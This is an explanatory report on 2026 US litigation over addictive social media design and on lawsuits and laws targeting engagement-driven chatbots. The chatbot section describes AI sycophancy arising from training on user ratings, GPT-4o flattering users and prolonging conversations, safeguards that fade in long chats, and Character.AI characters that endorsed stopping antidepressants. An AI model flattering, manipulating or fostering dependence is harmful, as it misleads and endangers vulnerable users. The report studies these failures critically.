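In October a different New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay a far larger penalty, $25 billion, in a privacy case. The lawsuit followed the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that obtained data from millions of Facebook profiles. The judge found that Facebook had kept making promises about users' data after its own employees warned that it couldn't keep them, according to Hendricks (2026) in *'No corporation is too powerful'*. The jury had counted almost 44 million violations, so the penalty came to about $570 for each. The case shows how expensive misleading statements can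 become when a court counts them by the number of people affected, though it did not involve infinite scroll. The state had argued that Meta would change only if its share price suffered. Schuettler (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* that Meta's shares rose 2% after the announcement, although investors were also waiting for quarterly results and knew that Meta would appeal.

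### Los Angeles

The day after the first New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a 20-year-old woman identified as Kaley, or KGM. She said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently and had failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

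Jurors assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*. If that applies to the whole award, Meta's share is $4.2 million, which the company took in about every 11 minutes last year, when its revenue exceeded $200 billion. The verdict did not require either company to change any features, although one campaigner said in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) that Big Tech's "free rein to addict and harm children is over". The verdict mattered mainly as a guide to thousands of similar lawsuits.

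In June the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or grant a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, maintaining that no single app can explain a teenager's mental health, and YouTube said it would appeal too.

A second Los Angeles trial was due to test claims against Meta and Snap by two more young women, aged 16 and 18. They said they had started using YouTube as early as age three and blamed features such as autoplay and infinite scroll for their compulsive use. Jury selection began on 28 October 2026. Meta had settled with one of the women days earlier and settled with the other on 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap reached an agreement with both on 2 November, during jury selection. The trial therefore produced no verdict, and the companies did not disclose the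 settlement amounts.

Other test cases had ended in much the same way. The two teenagers scheduled to follow Kaley settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. Claims Journal's *Snap Finalizing Settlement to Avoid LA Trial on Addiction Claims* (2026) quotes Mark Lanier, the lawyer for Kaley and the two young women, as saying that teenagers needed "real design changes" instead of "case-by-case patches". Private settlements are a poor way to get such changes. They compensate the people who sued, but they keep evidence out of open court and spare the company another verdict. States have more reason to hold out for product changes, and Meta agreed to several in its August deal with most states.

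### Whether it is addiction

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick argues in *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* that the courts relied on an idea that experts reject. He draws on an interview with Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, first published in Your Local Epidemiologist's *What many parents are missing about the social media verdict and addiction* (2026).

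Nesi explains that psychologists disagree about whether anything besides drugs and gambling can be addictive. Some think so, because people can lose control of other behaviours and carry on despite harm. Others object that studies rely on people's own reports and that many heavy users show no serious impairment. Nesi would use the word "addiction" for a small number of people who can't stop despite severe consequences, but not for most teenagers. The evidence that social media causes mental illness is mostly correlational, and experiments in which people gave it up have had mixed results.

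Masnick adds that Costa Ricans use social media as much as Americans do, yet their country ranks fourth in the 2026 World Happiness Report. This argument is weak because a product can harm some people in a country that is happy for other reasons. He has a better point about describing social media use as an addiction. In one experiment, two minutes of reading about social media as an addiction made users feel less in control of their habits and blame themselves more. If that finding holds up, campaigners who call feeds addictive may be making it harder for people to cut down.

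But Nesi is less critical of the lawsuits than Masnick is. She thinks reserving the word "addiction" for the worst cases strengthens the argument for holding platforms accountable. In her study of suicidal teenagers in hospital, a few had received an endless feed of posts about suicide, and she thinks it would be very hard to argue that social media had not contributed to their symptoms. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told the Associated Press that autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations play a very important role in problematic use.

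The dispute also affects the two cases differently. Kaley's jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, who could belong to Nesi's small group even if the average teenager is fine. Biedscheid found more broadly that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis across New Mexico, as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico court orders Meta to establish $567 million fund*. A claim about a whole state needs better evidence about typical users, which is thin. For instance, the time limits that Allcott and colleagues tested barely changed adults' well-being. The dispute affects the deception claims least, because a company can mislead people about its research whether or not the research was right.

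### Whether the lawsuits are really about speech

Masnick's legal objection is that claims about design are really claims about content. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he imagines an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every video shows paint drying. Nobody would get addicted or sue, so he concludes that the harm must come from the posts, which Section 230 protects. Meta made a similar argument when it asked the court to throw out the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. It said Kaley was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. The law professor Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the line between design and publishing decisions "illusory".

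The thought experiment shows that the features do little without interesting posts, but not that they add nothing when the posts are interesting. Testing that would require keeping the posts the same and changing the design. The 2020 election experiment came close to this, and use fell sharply without the ranking. But ranking is also the feature that most resembles an editor's work, which makes it harder for the plaintiffs to challenge. Autoplay and midnight notifications are easier to challenge, because a video has the same message whether or not it starts by itself. Judge Kuhl had a reasonable basis for treating some features as design, but Goldman is right that no clear line separates all of them from publishing.

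This is still unsettled. For example, Biedscheid included hidden like counts in his order a year after a federal appeals court blocked California's rule requiring them. Meta will probably point this out on appeal.

Masnick also worries about small websites, since every forum has to decide how to display its users' posts. An award equal to 11 minutes of Meta's revenue would close a forum run by volunteers, and legal fees might close it even if it won the case. In practice, small sites have some protection because they rarely have internal studies describing harm to their users. But if internal research helps plaintiffs win, a cautious lawyer will advise a large company to do less of it.

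Meta may have begun to act on that advice. Within days of Haugen's testimony, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussions about safety. In 2025, two former researchers told a Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had suppressed research on children's safety in virtual reality, but Meta denied this. The problem may predate the leak, since Béjar testified that "addiction" had become "a dirty word" at Meta by 2019. The EU's Digital Services Act partly addresses the problem by requiring the largest platforms to assess their risks every year.

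## The August 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

The states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026, and the lawyers expected it to last through October. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. According to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the two sides had been in talks for more than two years, with technical experts as well as lawyers taking part. The settlement is a consent judgment, which means that a court enters it as its own order and can enforce its terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, but the changes it agreed to make are binding, unlike its earlier voluntary tools.

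### What changes for teenagers

The central term limits users under 18 to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. The limit applies by default, and only a parent can lift it. A 15-year-old who watches Reels for 75 minutes after school and scrolls through Facebook for 45 minutes in the evening can't go back to either feed until the next day. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) says that time on any second account the company detects will also count toward the limit.

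Several other settings will also apply by default:

- Meta blocks teenagers from viewing or posting between midnight and 6 am, unless a parent lifts the block.
- It mutes notifications from 10 pm to 7 am and, during the school year, from 8 am to 3 pm.
- It prompts teenagers to pause after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and again when their total for the day reaches 60 and 90 minutes.
- It hides the number of likes and reactions on everyone's posts, including the teenager's own.

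Meta must also offer a chronological feed without personalised recommendations and a switch that turns off autoplay. Teenagers can choose these themselves, or a parent can require them.

Direct messages are exempt from the time limit, the night block and the school-hours mute, so the 15-year-old could still chat with friends at two in the morning. Videos of 22 minutes or more, about the length of a half-hour television episode without advertisements, are also exempt.

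The official summaries differ on how strict some of the terms are. *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a ban on showing like counts to teenagers, whereas Meta says it will hide them by default. The Alabama Attorney General's Office calls the pauses mandatory, and Meta calls them prompts. The second difference could matter a lot. Someone who scrolls for two hours without a break will see seven pauses before the limit stops her. If she has to wait each time, the pauses might work like the short delays in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. If she can dismiss them at once, TikTok's prompt, which barely reduced use, is a better comparison.

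The settlement leaves infinite scroll in place, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Autoplay and the personalised feed also stay on by default. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, objects that this leaves young people and their parents to find the safer design themselves. It cites Meta's data, made public through the lawsuits, which show that less than 1% of young American users were enrolled in parental supervision.

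If few parents ever open the controls, few will lift the two-hour limit, but few will require the chronological feed either. Parents may take more interest once a teenager starts asking for extra time, but Meta says nearly all younger teenagers keep the Teen Account restrictions that they need a parent's permission to remove. The two-hour limit will probably stay in place for most teenagers, while the feed option seems likely to go almost unused, as the optional setting for hiding likes did.

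### Measured against the campaign's demands

| What campaigners asked for | What Meta agreed to for teenagers | What Meta can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer notifications, gathered into digests by default | Mute most of them at night and during school | Send them one at a time for the rest of the day |
| Stopping points | Regular pauses and a two-hour limit | Use infinite scroll |
| Autoplay off unless the user turns it on | A switch to turn it off | Leave it on by default |
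| Success measured by benefits to people's lives | No equivalent | Set its goals by engagement |
| A business model that doesn't depend on attention | No equivalent | Sell advertising against time spent |

The settlement's notification terms come closest to what the insiders proposed. On school days, Meta will mute most notifications by default for 16 hours, which in some ways goes further than the digests in Harris's 2013 slides. George Volichenko's team at Instagram had also wanted quieter notifications and break reminders by default. Meta introduced much of this with Teen Accounts in 2024, but a court can now enforce the changes.

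The two-hour limit, on the other hand, is the kind of tool Harris had called misguided. It closes the app but mostly leaves alone the features that keep people scrolling. It also does nothing for adults, who were the main subject of his early complaints.

Insiders contributed more to the evidence than to the list of remedies. According to the privacy organisation EPIC, the states relied heavily on internal research and communications that Meta had to hand over during the lawsuit. Arturo Béjar testified in the week before the deal. James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to the "devastating evidence" at the trial and a bill before California's legislature. The talks had started about two years earlier, so the trial probably influenced the timing and amount of the settlement more than its individual terms.

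Béjar called the settlement "a significant milestone" but warned parents and officials not to take it as an all-clear. He wanted "effectiveness obligations", under which Meta would be judged by whether teenagers' experiences changed rather than by whether it had built the promised tools.

### The timetable and the auditor

The judge approved the settlement on the day the parties filed it, according to *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL* (Mealey's, 2026). It took effect the next day, 27 August, judging by the payment dates in PPC Land. Meta has until late December 2026 to introduce the pauses and the chronological feed, and until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit. None of these changes was due yet at the start of December 2026, but Meta already had to maintain existing protections, such as private accounts and restrictions on contact from suspicious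 adults.

By late August 2027, Meta must also be able to tell children under 13, teenagers and adults apart with a specified degree of accuracy. The other terms depend on this, because Meta can't apply them to teenagers it mistakes for adults.

The settlement binds Meta only in the participating states and territories. Meta says most of the terms last for ten years, but according to Alabama's summary, the daily limit and the pauses last only five. A child who turns 13 when the limit begins will be almost an adult when Meta is free to remove it, but younger children have no guarantee that it will last until they reach that age.

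An independent auditor will monitor Meta's compliance for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices choose the auditor together. The auditor can see raw data and internal documents, question staff, and take concerns directly to the committee. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

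The auditor will be able to see whether a tool changes what teenagers do, which could answer a question that has come up in almost every earlier case. But the public may not learn the answer. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, an organisation of people who have worked on platform safety, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential.

The court also barred Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features, which may be one of the more useful terms. If Adam Mosseri repeated his 2021 claim about how many teenagers kept their break reminders on, the states would at least have grounds to return to court.

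### The money

Headlines reported a settlement of $17 billion or $18 billion. The lower figure is the most Meta could owe the states under the main agreement, $17.1 billion, and the higher one adds a separate settlement with Texas for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Meta has guaranteed only about $12 billion. The officials who signed the deal announced different guaranteed sums, from $12.1 billion in the District of Columbia to $12.7 billion in California, which was quoting Meta (Fortune, 2026).

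Meta will pay the settlement over ten years. Carolina Rossini, writing in Fortune (2026), likened it to a 1% tax, which is about right or slightly high. With annual revenue of $200 billion, the full $17.1 billion would equal about 0.9% of Meta's revenue each year. The guaranteed part would equal about 0.6%, or a little more than two days' revenue. These shares will shrink if Meta keeps growing. Rossini thought the design terms mattered more than the money, which seems right for a company this size.

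Many commentators compared the deal to the tobacco settlements of the 1990s. Researchers interviewed in Terry College of Business' *Will Meta’s mega-settlement change social media?* doubt that it will have the same effect. The tobacco companies passed the cost on to smokers, and higher prices led people to smoke less. Instagram will stay free, so the payments won't discourage anyone from using it. This is a good reason to ignore the size of the payments when predicting how much teenagers will use Instagram, but the argument doesn't apply to the time limit, which restricts use directly.

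### Why Meta wants its rivals to join

Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept "substantively equivalent obligations" and make comparable payments. Meta's two-hour limit would then drop to one hour, and its night block would run from 10 pm to 7 am. In its own account of the settlement, Meta mentions only TikTok and YouTube, and ties half of the money to each.

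On the day of the settlement, Meta published an open letter urging TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures, even though their doing so would cost Meta $5 billion and tighten its own limits. Meta argued that when teenagers meet a restriction on one app, "they simply move to another".

A teenager might spend two and a half hours a day on Instagram and half an hour on TikTok. The two-hour limit cuts her time on Instagram by 30 minutes. If she spends them on TikTok instead, Meta loses half an hour of advertising to its competitor, and she is on her phone for as long as before. She may also keep the new habit after she turns 18. If both companies stopped her after an hour, Meta would lose even more of her time, but TikTok would no longer gain it.

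Harris had been making this argument since 2013 to explain why companies don't restrain themselves. Kelly Stonelake, who worked at Meta for 15 years before becoming a whistleblower, agreed with Meta that one company acting voluntarily is not enough. She added that it was "worth asking why it took a courtroom to get Meta there".

The clause also lets the states gain more money by persuading or forcing Meta's competitors to accept rules that Meta helped to write. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, calculates in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions* (Keller, 2026) that each attorney general gets about $235 million on average now and could eventually get $333 million, about $98 million more. Keller calls this a "bounty" and has found no precedent for it.

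The states had reasons to pursue the other companies even without the clause, and several were already suing or investigating them. The clause also gives the states a financial reason to prefer Meta's version of the rules. A time limit that exempts messages suits a company whose users message each other a lot. A ban on infinite scroll might do more for teenagers, but the states could collect the $5 billion without one.

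### The rules applied to past use

In November 2026 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) published a research letter estimating how much difference it would make if other companies also adopted the settlement's rules. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and her co-authors used records of app use from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a long-term American study of young people's development, to work out what the rules would have blocked. *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta* (Spangler, 2026) reports the main results, which cover five platforms: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat.

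| | Meta's two apps | All five platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Time the limit would block on heavy-use days | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Users whom the midnight block would affect | 77.8% | 88.3% |
| Time it would block on very late nights | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Late-night notifications blocked, on average | 9 | 25 |
| School-hours notifications blocked, on average | 14 | 37 |

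Meta's apps accounted for only 19.7% of the time these teenagers spent on the five platforms. A common standard would therefore mostly restrict time spent on its competitors' apps, which helps explain Meta's enthusiasm for one.

By itself, the two-hour limit on Meta's apps would barely reduce average use. Even if the 7.7% of teenagers who reach it did so every day, and each lost 58 minutes, the average across the whole group would fall by only about four and a half minutes a day. But an hour less a day is a large change for the heaviest users, whom the states were most worried about. The night block affects far more teenagers but takes less time from each.

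Hale called the figures "an outer limit", and the real effects will be smaller for several reasons. The calculation applies the rules to everyone, but parents can lift the limit and the night block. Some teenagers will pose as adults or open extra accounts. Meta has agreed to look for suspected second accounts, but an expert interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) thought a determined teenager could find a way round. Records of time spent in an app may also include the messaging and long videos that the settlement exempts.

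The letter estimates how many minutes Meta would have blocked, but teenagers' total screen time might have fallen by less, because some could have switched from Instagram to another app such as TikTok. Past records can't show whether they would have done that or gone to sleep, for example.

The five-platform column needs the most caution. It appears to apply a single two-hour limit to each teenager's combined use of all the apps, which no company has agreed to. If the other companies accepted Meta's terms, each would enforce its own one-hour limit. A teenager could then spend an hour each on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, which is an hour more than the shared limit would allow. The 63.1% is best read as a measure of how much teenagers use these platforms in total.

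The night block may do more good per minute than the daily limit. In an earlier paper, Hale and two colleagues found that on nights when young people used their phones more than they usually did, they fell asleep over an hour later and slept at least 20 minutes less. Because the paper compared each person with themselves, the result can't be explained by heavy users being bad sleepers in general. But people may pick up their phones because they can't sleep, in which case blocking Instagram at midnight would help less than one would expect from these figures.

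### TikTok's deal with Alabama

Alabama was preparing to become the first state to take TikTok to trial, in September 2026, according to *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). TikTok settled late that month instead. Keller reports that TikTok will pay the state $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general also settle with the company.

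Some of the wording in TikTok's agreement is identical to Meta's, but Keller considers TikTok's product commitments "pretty weak" by comparison. The deal also attracted much less attention. The parties filed it at 4:30 on a Friday afternoon, and the official copy wasn't searchable.

TikTok has copied the idea of paying for other people's agreement, but its clause rewards Alabama if other states settle with TikTok, whereas Meta's rewards the states for holding its competitors to Meta's standard. A state that accepts weak terms from TikTok risks its share of Meta's $5 billion, because those terms may not count as equivalent to Meta's. That risk gives officials a reason to hold out for stronger terms, which is the best argument for the bounty that Keller criticises. It evidently wasn't enough in Alabama, which is party to both settlements and could get an extra $183.8 million from TikTok, well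 above the $98 million that an average attorney general could get from Meta's clause.

One state's agreement on weaker terms seems unlikely to trigger Meta's tighter limits. At the end of November, Spangler still listed TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat as outside the Meta settlement. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, has warned all three that "our expectations are clear".

### Whether a settlement is the right way to do this

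California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the settlement would make social media "less dangerous for our kids". Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, said young people had asked for these protections for years, and singled out the feed option, quieter notifications and hidden likes. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law, which sues technology companies, thought the deal relied too much on parents and should instead have changed the algorithms that keep children on the apps. These reactions are partly about different terms. Notifications and likes will change for teenagers by default, but the algorithm will change only for those who ask.

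Keller objects mainly to how the states got these terms. Keller argues that the First Amendment prevents states from passing many of the laws they would like, so they get the same results through private agreements. For example, the settlement provides for hidden like counts, which a court had stopped California from requiring. Clay Calvert, writing for the think tank AEI, lists the related criticism that the deal amounts to "regulatory capture via litigation".

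Meta's consent partly answers this, because a company may decide for itself whether to show a like count. But the restrictions also affect teenagers who want to read or post after midnight, and nobody consulted them. The judge had overseen the case for years, but she approved the settlement on the day she received the joint request, so outsiders had no real chance to object. By contrast, Fairplay's Haley Hinkle argued that Meta had now admitted that law enforcers can regulate its design, which goes too far. Companies often agree in settlements to terms a court might never have ordered, and Meta can still challenge future design laws.

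The age checks raise a separate problem for adults. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has called the settlement a bad deal for teenagers and all other users. Meta has to collect or analyse information about everyone on its apps to find the teenagers. The settlement tries to limit this, but an article in Lawfare argues that it still threatens people's ability to use the internet anonymously, which American courts have long protected. The article also quotes the foundation's earlier warning that people who hand over data to prove their age can't be certain what a website will do with it. Looser checks would protect privacy better, but would let more 14-year-olds pass as adults and avoid every rule in the settlement.

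Two states rejected the deal. Florida's attorney general accused the others of settling for "peanuts" and is still suing. New Mexico's, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the terms were weaker than what his state had won at trial. The settlement's time limit, at least, looks stricter. It allows two hours a day, or about 60 hours a month, while the New Mexico judge allowed 90. Meta has also agreed to be bound by the settlement, but says it will appeal the New Mexico order.

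## Campaigns over chatbots built to hold attention

Several of the groups that had fought Meta over its feeds also took on chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology advised lawyers who sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Matthew Bergman's Social Media Victims Law Center represented families in cases against both companies. Common Sense Media, the Center for Humane Technology's partner in the 2018 Truth About Tech campaign, tested chatbots using accounts set up for teenagers.

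### How a chatbot learns to flatter

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI scores them on qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of response that score well. Suppose 50 out of 100 people give a thumbs-up to an answer that points out the flaws in their business plan, while 70 out of 100 give one to an answer that calls the plan brilliant. A model trained on those ratings will learn to praise bad plans. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this habit of agreeing with users and praising them.

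In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score used in training, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that users in a trial preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it flattered people and was too eager to keep them talking. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, giving usage figures more weight than employees' doubts, as managers at Instagram did when they refused to turn on break reminders by default.

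As soon as OpenAI updated ChatGPT, users complained that it was absurdly flattering, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI responded very quickly, but to customers rather than campaigners. The fix was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic, and that version stayed in use until the summer.

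Chatbots can also hold a user's attention in ways other than flattery. Character.AI gave its chatbots personalities and advertised them as "AI that feels alive". Memory lets a chatbot ask on Tuesday about the break-up someone described on Monday. Tech Justice Law's *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, about another family's lawsuit, says GPT-4o combined memory with flattery, mirrored emotions and follow-up questions that prolonged conversations. Each of these features can also be useful. For instance, memory saves people from explaining their circumstances every time.

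Companies that make their chatbots less flattering risk disappointing users. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), most participants given a choice of response styles preferred the sycophantic AI. They chose it because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. After three weeks of using it, people were nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real-world social life.

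An earlier experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), randomly assigned 800 people to a flattering or an unflattering version of GPT-4o. But the researchers had told the unflattering version to treat whatever the user had done as unjustified and morally unacceptable. People may well prefer flattery to a scolding without preferring it to the balanced advice that campaigners want companies to offer.

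### The Center's part in two lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become dependent on the company's chatbots. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, the Center researched the product's design, taught the lawyers how it worked and helped shape their public arguments.

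Character.AI asked the judge to dismiss the case on free speech grounds. She refused in May 2025, saying she was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output is speech. The free speech group FIRE objects in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that she analysed the question only briefly. She did not have to revisit the question at trial because Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle this and similar cases, according to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

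Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. He had started using ChatGPT for homework and later discussed suicide with it. The Center for Humane Technology helped launch the case and advised the lawyers on the technology. The family alleges that OpenAI put continued engagement ahead of his safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). Repeated referrals to help do not rule out harm from a chatbot's other messages.

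Gretchen Krueger, a former OpenAI employee who worked on policy research, tested the company's technology in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the Times that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The Raines' lawyers expect to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release of GPT-4o, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project. If they do, the case will resemble those against Meta, in which employees' warnings helped to show what the company knew.

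In its accounts of the two cases, the Center lists Senate testimony, official inquiries and chatbot bills in seven states among their effects, but no product changes. The Center was more directly involved in these cases than in the states' lawsuits against Meta, but nobody outside the legal teams can separate its contribution from the lawyers' or from that of the parents, whose testimony drew much of the attention.

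### The order of events

The dates help to show which changes the lawsuits could have caused.

| Date | Change | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Character.AI adds a separate model for under-18s and a notice after an hour's use | Garcia sues in October |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI starts to withdraw the GPT-4o update | Three days of complaints from users |
| 4 August 2025 | ChatGPT starts suggesting breaks during long sessions | Reports of users becoming delusional |
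| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, a less flattering default model | The same reports |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls | The Raines sue on 26 August; regulators and two state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | More families sue; California passes a chatbot law |

OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued, and GPT-5 also came out before the suit, so the lawsuit can't have prompted either. OpenAI had already received worrying emails from users and completed a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use ChatGPT more, but the result gave the company a reason to investigate further.

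The lawsuit is a much better explanation for the parental controls, which OpenAI announced about a week later. OpenAI developed them with Common Sense Media, according to The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025). Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off its voice or memory. But a teenager has to agree to link accounts and can disconnect at any time, according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Rolls Out New Parental Controls to Help Protect Kids* (2025). Instagram's experience suggests that few families will use such optional controls.

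Character.AI made the most drastic change. It announced on 29 October that under-18s would lose open-ended chat, its main product, and limited them to two hours a day in the meantime. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributed the decision to lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. The Markup (2025) reported that Common Sense Media, a leading campaigner, had called in April for a legal ban on companion chatbots for children, so the company was voluntarily doing much of what the group wanted. The new policy came a year after Garcia sued, whereas Instagram took almost three years to make the smaller change of turning Take a Break on by default for teenagers.

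Chatbot companies responded faster, probably for several reasons. The lawsuits concerned children's deaths, and the companies' own software had written the messages in question, so the companies couldn't easily blame other users. Lawyers, reporters and legislators had already spent years on similar arguments about social media. Character.AI was also much smaller than Meta and less able to withstand a long series of lawsuits.

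### California's law and its successors

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Legislators had introduced it and a stricter bill after Sewell Setzer's death, according to CSBA's *Social companion bots need stronger safeguards to protect minors*. The law requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to tell users that they are talking to a machine if they might think otherwise. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take steps to prevent sexual content and must remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue.

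The reminder is a weak requirement. A chatbot need not show it to a 15-year-old who chats for just under three hours, and one who chats for longer can dismiss it. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which Harris had compared to slot machines in 2013, but legislators removed that restriction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the stricter bill, which would have restricted emotionally manipulative chatbots for children, because he feared it might stop children from using chatbots at all.

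Newsom signed SB 243 about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, but the law doesn't require companies to exclude minors. It may still have influenced the decision by giving families another reason to sue. The campaign for stronger state laws continued in 2026. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, includes a model law against manipulative chatbots for children. JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, followed its earlier study of chatbots with *AI Chatbots* (2026), which covers companionship and minors.

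### What testers have found

The best evidence of improvement is for GPT-5. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and Common Sense Media found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o did and gave more specific advice. The MIT lab that had worked with OpenAI found it much improved in simulated crises but still poor at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The change was to the default model, so people didn't have to find a setting to benefit.

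Common Sense Media and the Stanford lab tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI for four months and reported in November 2025 that the chatbots were still far from safe enough for teenagers in distress. The chatbots had improved at suicide prevention but missed signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis. Klein (2025) reports in *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* that the researchers advised teenagers not to use them for emotional support at all. Common Sense Media had just helped OpenAI design its parental controls, which makes the criticism more credible.

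OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during long conversations, the kind a dependent user is most likely to have. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) reported the same weakness on Character.AI in January, where two of the characters it tested eventually supported a user's plan to come off antidepressants. The ban on open-ended chat does not protect an adult in that position.

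Nobody seems to have published data on whether ChatGPT's break reminders shorten conversations. OpenAI gave no figures when it introduced them, and the pop-up has a "Keep chatting" button. TikTok's prompt cut teenagers' use by only 1.4%, which is a discouraging precedent, although someone chatting about a tax return may be more willing to stop than someone watching videos.

Outsiders know little about Character.AI's age checks either. Child safety advocates praised the ban, but some people questioned how the company would verify ages, according to *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (Bloomberg Government, 2025). A year later, state attorneys general said that 2.1 million of the company's 21 million American accounts belonged to minors, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) reported. The figure may include old accounts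 and teenagers using features that were still open to them, so it doesn't show that the ban failed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many minors the checks mistook for adults.

The Center wants to fill some of these gaps with what it calls psychosocial evaluations, which test how AI affects people's minds and relationships. It is building a prototype but has so far described difficulties, not results. A test with a single question misses harm that builds up over hundreds of messages. A longer test needs a simulated user, who may not behave like a real one, and usually another AI to grade the answers. Testers also tend to connect directly to a model, without the instructions and interface that a company adds for the public. Character.AI doesn't offer researchers a direct connection.

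Two published benchmarks could embarrass a company into improving its model, but neither can show that a real person became less dependent. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* describes HumaneBench, which a separate group called Building Humane Technology created. It tested 15 models with 800 prompts, and only four kept their safeguards under pressure, such as instructions to disregard users' well-being. MIT's ImpactBench compares ten models across 48,540 simulated conversations, according to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*.

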